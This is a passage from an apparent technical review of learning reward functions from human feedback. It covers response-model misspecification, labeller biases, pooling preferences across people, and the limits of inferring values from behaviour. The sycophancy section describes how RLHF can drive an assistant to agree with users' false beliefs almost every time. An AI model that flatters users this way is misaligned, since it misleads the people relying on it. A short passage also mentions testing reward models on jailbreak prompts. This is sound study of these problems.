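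Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a one. To see why, take a learner with two equally likely candidates, one that puts A ahead by 2 and one that puts B ahead by 2. A really is better, but the labeller is careless, with a true β of 0.2, and so picks A only 60% of the time. In about a third of all runs of five choices, B will win the majority. Suppose B wins three to two:

| β the learner assumes | Probability it gives to the wrong candidate |
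|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.995% |

Ghosal and colleagues prove that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident, and that when the labeller makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the labeller never makes mistakes, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. The researchers therefore advise builders who cannot estimate β to err on the low side.

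This advice is less safe when the learner also chooses which feedback to ask for. In one simulation, demonstrations had a β of 0.1 and comparisons a β of 10. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for both underestimated how informative the comparisons were, so it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Demonstrations were the most informative type when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative at low β. Someone giving a demonstration can choose any route, so a less rational person often chooses one that reveals little, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only informative options.

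The human evidence comes from only seven people, who gave demonstrations through slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, especially when the learner chose its own queries, but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Calibration also requires people to act for a while on a reward function that someone else gives them. For a language assistant, the nearest equivalent would be to mix questions with known answers into the labelling, but a labeller who is reliable on easy questions may not be reliable on hard ones.

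### Errors that do not average out

A lower β protects a learner from random errors, but not from systematic ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose this person smokes on 90 of 100 occasions. Under the Boltzmann rule, the learner infers that the reward for smoking exceeds the reward for not smoking by 2.2 if β is 1 and by 11 if β is 0.2. No positive β makes this difference negative, and more observations of the same behaviour make the learner more certain that the person prefers smoking. The learner might therefore predict accurately how often the person smokes while being wrong about what the person values.

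Evans and colleagues instead put specific biases into the response model. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. Offered $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, because the two amounts are discounted to about $3.23 and $3.44, but switches to the $100 once day 30 arrives.

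Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the donut 6, the café is two steps beyond the shop, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to it. Eight steps before the shop, the café counts for 0.91 and the donut for 0.67, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the donut counts for 6 and the café for 3.3. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

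The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and degree of foresight together from the observed routes. In one test, the walker chose donuts twice and the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The full model gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café. When 120 people judged similar walks, after earlier episodes that suggested a taste for the café, they also rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

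A probability of 0.59 is barely better than a coin toss. It is this low because the model allows for biases, and each bias adds another explanation for the same behaviour. For example, the sophisticated walker's detour could also mean that she wanted the noodle shop along the way and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues also wrote the list of possible biases by hand. Learning the planner (the whole process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour) from behaviour is much harder.

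### The default against the correct bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. They compared learners that were given the correct bias with one that always modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This default did so badly that ignoring the behaviour could be better. Their random test worlds had 64 candidate reward functions, so a learner that starts with equal probabilities and observes nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64. The default could end up below that because updating on behaviour with the wrong model can lower the probability of the true reward function.

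One of their grid worlds shows how this happens. A person walks across ice with holes in it and can reach either a reward near the bottom or one further away at the top. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they don't consider the top reward and walk to the bottom one. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the top reward were not much larger, so the default learner infers that it isn't, even when the top reward is worth four times as much. A learner that accounts for the four-step limit infers nothing about the top reward from the path.

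In many cases, their learners still did much better than the Boltzmann default when they assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring short-sightedness.

Biased choices can even reveal more about a person's preferences than rational ones, if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the learner gained 0.70. Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person picks A whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, but a Boltzmann-rational person makes more errors when the gap is small, so their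 error rate shows its size.

Ghosal and colleagues tested some of the same biases and were less pessimistic about the Boltzmann rule. Fitting β worked better than setting it to 1 for short-sighted people and for people who care only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, and it often did much worse than using the correct bias model. Part of the harm Chan and colleagues found may therefore come from setting β as high as 10, though neither group tested this directly.

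### How wrong the response model can be

No builder will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both results use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the response model from the person's true behaviour as the measure of error. This is the average log-ratio of the true probability of what the person does to the model's probability for it. If a person chooses A 73% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.002.

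The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset, any assumed model and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that amount in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on an unusual sample of their behaviour.

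The proof constructs such a person by altering the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. This person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues numbers in a range just below 1, which is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from the model. The one recorded choice falls in that range, so the learner infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues regard such people as unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur exactly where the data are.

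The encouraging theorem rules such cases out with an assumption called strong log-concavity, and gives the bound

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The number c measures how sharply the evidence favours some parameter values over others. The log-probability of an action, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere by at least c, so it has at most one peak. Once an action becomes less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again at higher values.

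For a single comparison with β = 1, the bend is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 when A leads by 4. If the learner allows gaps of up to 4, c is at most 0.018 and the factor 2/c is at least about 113. A divergence of 0.002 then permits a squared error of about 0.23, which is an error of about half a point. The guarantee is therefore weak wherever labellers are nearly unanimous.

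The assumption can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the curve has two peaks. The five comparisons between correct, longer answers and incorrect, shorter ones violate the assumption in another way. The likelihood is the same however credit is split between correctness and length, so c is zero and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that a single reward function fits best.

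In their experiments, the reward error shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. This held for simulated biases in grid worlds and in a moon-landing game, and for a model of ten real players who tended to misjudge gravity. These results are reassuring about common biases, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter, so the learner could not mistake the effect of one feature for that of another.

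Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They find that when inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions, very mild errors in the response model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing which behaviour is best. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are also close together, even though the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other. Their measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies (rules for acting) in the same order. They call a response model robust to an error if the inferred reward stays within a set distance of the true one, whatever the true reward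 function is.

By this standard, the choice of default matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a model that assumes people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds. When there is only one kind of feedback, a wrong β is one of these harmless errors, because it rescales the reward and preserves the order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms the difference between the two models, but finds that inference in general can be highly sensitive to the response model.

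The two results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function, while Hong and colleagues bound an average under favourable conditions. A builder has good reason to improve the response model, but a close fit doesn't show that the inferred reward is nearly right. In Hong and colleagues' first theorem, the model fits almost perfectly and the inferred reward can still be far off.

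### From a taste for agreement to a sycophantic assistant

The experiments described so far date from 2015 to 2022, and none involved a language model. For assistants, the best-studied systematic error in the labels is a preference for answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how this preference passes from the labels into the assistant. The paper considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divides the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

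Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can shift the reward from one group to the other. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the difference in mean reward between the two groups equals the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every pair, the mean reward for agreeing answers is 0.41 higher than for correcting ones.

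As before, reinforcement learning weights each answer by e^(r/λ). Suppose the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and answers within each group have equal rewards. With λ = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5 and the rate reaches 27%. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the rate reaches 94%. The model now agrees with false beliefs almost every time, although the labellers only mildly favoured agreement and the reward model reproduced their choices perfectly.

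Lowering the assumed β would not help, because it would multiply the lead of 0.41 by a constant without changing its sign, as it did for the smoker.

A majority for agreement doesn't always cause the problem, however. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs, but only 1% of the time on a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then −0.09, so correction has the higher mean reward. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the average log-odds determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement rise even when the average is negative.

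Real labels never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of a poor fit. If every choice probability lies between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the learned reward is still guaranteed to favour agreement when labellers' average log-odds of choosing it exceed 0.22. Labellers who choose agreement 56% of the time would meet this condition. The derivation assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, but its prediction held in a best-of-n test. Drawing more candidates increased agreement on the roughly 30–40% of measured prompts where the reward model favoured it, and reduced agreement on the rest.

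Labellers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, feedback from an assistant's own users would be riskier than feedback from independent labellers.

### Labellers who look only briefly

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops the assumption that β is the same for every comparison. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

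η + β · (R(A) − R(B))

where R is the reward the labeller would assign after careful thought. Here β measures how much attention that particular comparison gets, and η covers any pull that has nothing to do with the careful judgement, such as a habit of picking the first answer.

Labels can split 55 to 45 for two reasons. The answers may be almost equally good, with a gap of 0.2 and β = 1, or one may be much better, with a gap of 4, but for a reason so hard to notice that β is only 0.05. For example, two answers about a medicine might be identical except for a misplaced decimal point in the dose. A Bradley–Terry model would fit a gap of 0.2 in both cases. Xing argues that the differences that are hard to notice are often the ones that matter most for safety.

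Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have careful rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version of this example, with each pair compared equally often.

| Comparison | Careful reward gap | β | Labellers choose the better answer | Fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
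| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better option in all three pairs, but the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. C's flaws are obvious when labellers compare it with B but easy to miss when they compare it with A. With a single β for all three pairs, A's narrow win over C counts as evidence that A is not much better than C.

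More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Xing proves that if η and β can vary between pairs, any reward function can reproduce the observed choice rates. Low attention also reduces the information in each label, which is proportional to β². When the true gap between two answers is 1 and nothing else influences the choice, a learner needs at least 4 labels if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1, to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. A builder with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from fewer comparisons that labellers have the time and tools to check.

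An auditor can check for uneven attention, because it stops the log-odds from adding up as a single scale requires. In the table, the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but the observed value for A over C is 0.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in public votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, they accounted for 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The effect is real but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that attention is the cause. This check would also miss a consistent bias towards agreement, because that adds a fixed bonus to every agreeing answer and the log-odds still add up.

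Xing recommends recording how long labellers take. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. β also varied between people, with the most sensitive participant responding about six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. Response times are easy to collect, but participants in the bar task could see everything they needed to make the judgement. A labeller who never notices the misplaced decimal point may take just as long as one choosing between two equally good answers.

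## Deciding between one reward function and several

A builder can allow for labellers who differ in sensitivity, as those in the bar task did, by giving each one a separate β while keeping one reward function for all of them. Standard reward-model training assumes that every comparison comes from a single ranking shared by all labellers. This ranking must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must also be stable, so that if a question is repeated a week later, the answer changes only through random error. These are hard defaults, because the reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not who labelled the pair or when.

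### What a single scale buys

The main advantage of a single scale is that it needs less data. To rank 1,000 answers to a prompt, a builder has to estimate 999 score differences on a single scale, compared with 499,500 separate probabilities if every pair can behave differently. A single scale also lets the builder use comparisons of A with B and B with C to predict how A will do against C, a pair that labellers may never have compared.

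A single scale is also easy to use. Picking the best of 16 drafts takes 16 scores, while a model that judges pairs directly may need all 120 comparisons. If those comparisons form a cycle, there may be no best draft. The builder can also pool everyone's labels in one dataset without tracking who gave them.

Individual people's preferences seem fairly transitive. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations as relatively rare. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs. 55 of the students never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%.

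Some apparent violations of transitivity result from how they are counted. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on an earlier study of that name, reanalysed the data from 30 people who had each made 200 choices between lotteries in which larger prizes were less likely. The original study's index classified 18 people as intransitive. When the reanalysis used formal statistical models, a transitive model fitted 14 people best, a model that allows intransitivity fitted 7 best, and there was too little evidence to decide for the other 9. For six of the 14, the best model was one in which a person's ranking is always transitive but can change from one choice to the next.

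There is less evidence on whether people's preferences between language-model answers are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their underlying preferences may not have changed, since someone with a fixed preference who picks the preferred answer 80% of the time would, ignoring ties, agree with themselves at exactly this rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

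### When a majority and a minority disagree

Pooling can go wrong even if each labeller is perfectly transitive and stable. Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer A by 2 units, one third prefer B by 10, and each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1. Then

P(A over B) = (2/3)·σ(2) + (1/3)·σ(−10) ≈ 0.587

pooled reward gap = log(0.587 / 0.413) ≈ 0.35

mean utility gap = (2/3)·2 − (1/3)·10 = −2

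About 58.7% of choices go to A, so the pooled model scores A about 0.35 higher than B, even though B's mean utility is 2 higher. The labels barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B. If its members preferred B by 5 instead of 10, the share choosing A would rise only to 58.9%, while B's lead in mean utility would shrink to 0.33.

The mean of −2 is valid only if one unit of utility represents the same amount for everyone, and the choices can't establish that. Someone who prefers B by 10 with β = 1 chooses between A and B with the same probabilities as someone who prefers B by 2 with β = 5. If the minority are like the second person, A has the higher mean utility, by 0.67. A builder who wants to give stronger preferences more weight therefore needs evidence of strength from outside the comparisons, and a view on how to compare strength between people.

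*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case. An assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few users who need it. Income here is an example of what the paper calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are a labeller's identity, their mood and the instructions they were following.

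### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. The learned rewards rank answers by their average probability of winning against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a learner that can give any answer any score.

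The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and the mean. Suppose that labellers always pick the answer they prefer, and that 60% of them value A at 6, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.4 |
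| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others by majority and has by far the highest mean utility, but the pooled reward model ranks B first because everyone puts B above C. If the builder had left C out of the dataset, A would have ranked first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the builder sampled.

Labellers can exploit this. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and A comes first with 60%. This incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, and it matters most when labellers care about the result and know what their answers will train.

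Pooling does recover the order of mean utilities when individual deviations from each answer's mean utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution, provided that distribution is not too unusual. Ordinary variation in taste may come close to this. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because people disagree about it far more than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can recover the order of mean utilities in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. But they don't claim that mean utility is always the better target. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

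### Learning a spread instead of a score

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the choice rule becomes

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2 gives A a 92% chance of winning if both standard deviations are 1, but only 68% if both are 3. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this spread doesn't disappear with more data, because it represents disagreement that the model's inputs can't explain. A summary statistic, r², gives the share of variation in utility that the inputs do explain.

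Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They left out which instruction each labeller had followed. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the model detected the conflict without that information. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of utility values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. Because r² depends so much on the version, it is more useful for comparing datasets than as a fixed threshold.

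They also tested whether the spread could help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of an assistant. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of these prompts. The second distributional version preferred it on 32.1% when they ranked answers by their mean score, but on 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile, near the bottom of each answer's range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. This cautious scoring works when disagreement is a warning sign, as it is for an answer that is helpful but dangerous. It would wrongly penalise the Pell Grant advice for being controversial.

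A spread also doesn't show which groups of labellers disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of labeller, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, a 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone slightly prefers it. Keeping labeller identifiers takes little effort and preserves information that anonymous pooling discards.

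### Cycles

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, with every pair compared equally often. The best-fitting single reward function gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people were indifferent among them.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual's preferences are consistent. For example, three equal groups might have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If everyone picks their preferred answer 80% of the time, the majority's answer in each pair gets 60% of the choices.

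Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases Bradley–Terry training finds the closest single-scale approximation to the observed choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weighting can determine which option ranks first. If the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though labellers choose B over C 60% of the time.

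A good fit doesn't prove a shared scale either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. So if a builder takes every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, the data will fit a single scale regardless of what people prefer.

### Do richer models do better?

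*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to the ordinary score. In the simplest version, each answer gets a reward and an arrow of length 1 in a plane. The log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference in rewards plus a term that depends on the angle from A's arrow to B's. Three answers with equal rewards and arrows 120° apart can produce the 60% cycle above.

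They trained this hybrid, a single-scale model and an earlier arrows-only model on the same preference data, then tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the single-scale model averaged 70.10%, the two arrows-only versions 70.08% and 69.69%, and the better hybrid 70.95%. The single-scale model beat that hybrid on mathematics, though, 64.48% to 60.11%. With the smaller Gemma-2B as the base, the hybrid led the single-scale model by more, 57.63% to 55.93%.

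These gains are too small to show that cycles matter in practice. In the larger Llama hybrid, dropping the requirement that arrows have length 1 raised the average from 70.67% to 71.25%, so a minor design choice made almost as much difference as the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues showed that their model can learn cycles, but they showed this only on synthetic data that they had built to contain cycles.

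Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use several transitive scales. For each choice, their model draws one scale at random, with fixed probabilities, and then applies a noisy Bradley–Terry rule on that scale. They fitted it to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and a third had the remaining 15%. A single ranking would have almost completely hidden the preferences in the second component.

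Chawla and colleagues then tested whether using up to five scales predicted the choices of seven language models better than using one, on pairs withheld from training. Using several scales improved predictions on the moral dilemmas and on questions about radioactive half-lives, but helped little or not at all on jokes and city populations. These results are relevant to preference learning because developers also use language models as judges.

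The half-lives suggest that not every component represents a set of values, since a question about half-lives has a correct answer. One model's main component ranked Denver 41st among 50 cities by population, while two smaller components ranked it third. Extra components can represent either confusion or disagreement. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

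Personalised reward models are meant to go further and predict what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. Both answers in a pair are supposed to be good in general, but one follows criteria specific to the user who asked the question and the other is designed to violate them. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly after fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B.

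| Method | What it adds to a pooled scale | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Nothing | 59.32 | 57.53 | 60.89 |
| GPO | Adapts to a group from a few examples | 58.80 | 66.53 | 67.60 |
| VPL | A hidden variable for each user | 58.27 | 67.31 | 67.01 |
| PAL | A mixture of preference types | 48.76 | 49.34 | 51.49 |
| SynthesizeMe | A written persona for each user | 59.97 | 58.34 | 62.35 |

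On arts questions, the pooled scale did better than three of the four personalised methods. GPO and VPL gained 6 to 10 points in the other two areas, while PAL did no better than guessing. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several.

A generic single-scale model, InternLM2-7B, beat all five with 65.97%, 71.69% and 74.95%, without seeing any information about the user. It was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores partly to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people like. Their human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen answers. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score in any area, 75.94%.

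Adding information about the user can make a reward model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave generic reward models a user's past questions, accuracy fell, but it recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. So a more flexible model won't necessarily work better just because people differ. It also needs enough evidence about each person, in a form it can use.

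### Whose opinions the single scale matches

A builder who keeps one reward function should find out whose views it represents. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions with no correct answer. Each model scored every possible reply. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the Boltzmann rule's exponential formula, then measured how closely they matched the percentages of respondents who gave each reply, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

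On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in many countries, models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Which groups they matched best varied less from model to model. On OpinionQA, which uses US surveys and covers 60 demographic groups, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting a model to take a group's perspective overcame these biases.

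The absolute values should be interpreted cautiously because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would turn a 73–27 split between two replies into 88–12 without changing how the model ranks them. A model with small score gaps will also look closest to groups whose members disagree most among themselves, which could explain part of the shared pattern. The results also don't show where the opinions came from, since a reward model's values can come from its base model as well as from labellers.

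### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adding scales or recruiting more representative labellers wouldn't solve the underlying problem. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation, so a system can't simply look them up as basic facts about a person. Some values may also have no common measure. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may prefer neither, yet not consider them equal. A slightly higher salary for the doctor would break a tie, but it may not settle this choice. A single score can't represent such a person's preferences, because equal scores would make any improvement decisive.

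They also object to adding up preferences across people. The total may not reflect welfare or what people could reasonably accept, and it mixes judgements about whether an answer meets a norm with judgements about what someone wants overall. They propose aligning a system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. Such a standard could require the college assistant to mention financial aid to anyone who might qualify, even if most users would rather skip it.

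A defender of reward models can reply that a scalar is only a workable summary, and that an assistant that gives one answer must trade off competing considerations somehow. Some evidence supports this reply. Individuals' preferences are mostly transitive, pooling recovers the order of mean utilities when disagreement is similar across answers, and the single scale scored within a point of the alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

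The reply is much weaker for a general assistant. A summary that predicts most choices can still be wrong about the few that matter greatly to a minority, and a score doesn't show when an assistant should present two options instead of picking one. But role-based standards don't remove the need for a response model. Labellers still have to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and they will disagree about that too. If the builder collects their judgements as comparisons and pools them, the Borda count will determine what the standard means in practice.

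## Using simplicity to choose among explanations of behaviour

Every response model so far rests on a view of how people choose. A builder who prefers not to take one could have the learner consider every possible account of a person's wants and errors, keep those that fit the person's behaviour, and favour the simplest. Scientists often choose between theories this way, following a rule called Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the rule fails here, because a very simple account of someone's behaviour can be badly wrong about what they want.

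### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function, a planner and a policy. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The policy π is the resulting behaviour, meaning what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if p(R) = π, that is, if the planner turns the reward function into exactly that behaviour.

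Suppose someone always buys dark chocolate when a shop offers dark and milk. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Explanation | Reward for dark | Reward for milk | Planner | Predicted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes dark and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Dark |
| Dislikes dark and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Dark |
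| Wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and buys dark | Dark |

A grocery service trying to give this person what they like would order dark under the first explanation, milk under the second, and either one under the third.

The first explanation seems sensible only because the example contains no mistakes. Suppose the same person also grabs a milk bar whenever there are some beside the till, and regrets it every time. Most of us would say that they prefer dark and give in to impulse. But a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward never acts against its reward function, so the reward function has to give 1 point to dark on the shelf and 1 point to milk at the till. Under this explanation, the person wants exactly what they buy. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair degenerate, along with its reversed version and the habit explanation. All three restate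 the policy without giving a believable account of which purchases were mistakes.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy. Watching someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. They call this a no-free-lunch result and compare it to Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

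More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, and every reward function still fits it. By contrast, a learner that knows someone always acts optimally can resolve much of the usual ambiguity about their rewards by watching them in enough different environments.

They also cite a bound by Everitt and colleagues on what this ignorance can cost. Here regret applies to a whole policy, as the gap between its total reward and the best available. For any policy π that an assisting system might follow,

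max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

For some reward function, the system's policy falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible. This follows from the reward function with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. If the system's policy falls short of the best by x under that function, it falls short by M − x when every reward changes sign, because the worst policy is then the best. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

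For the grocery service, suppose the preferred chocolate is worth 1 and the other −1, so M is 2. Always ordering dark has a regret of 0 if the person likes dark and 2 if they like milk. Tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less, even with a complete record of the person's purchases.

### What a simplicity prior changes

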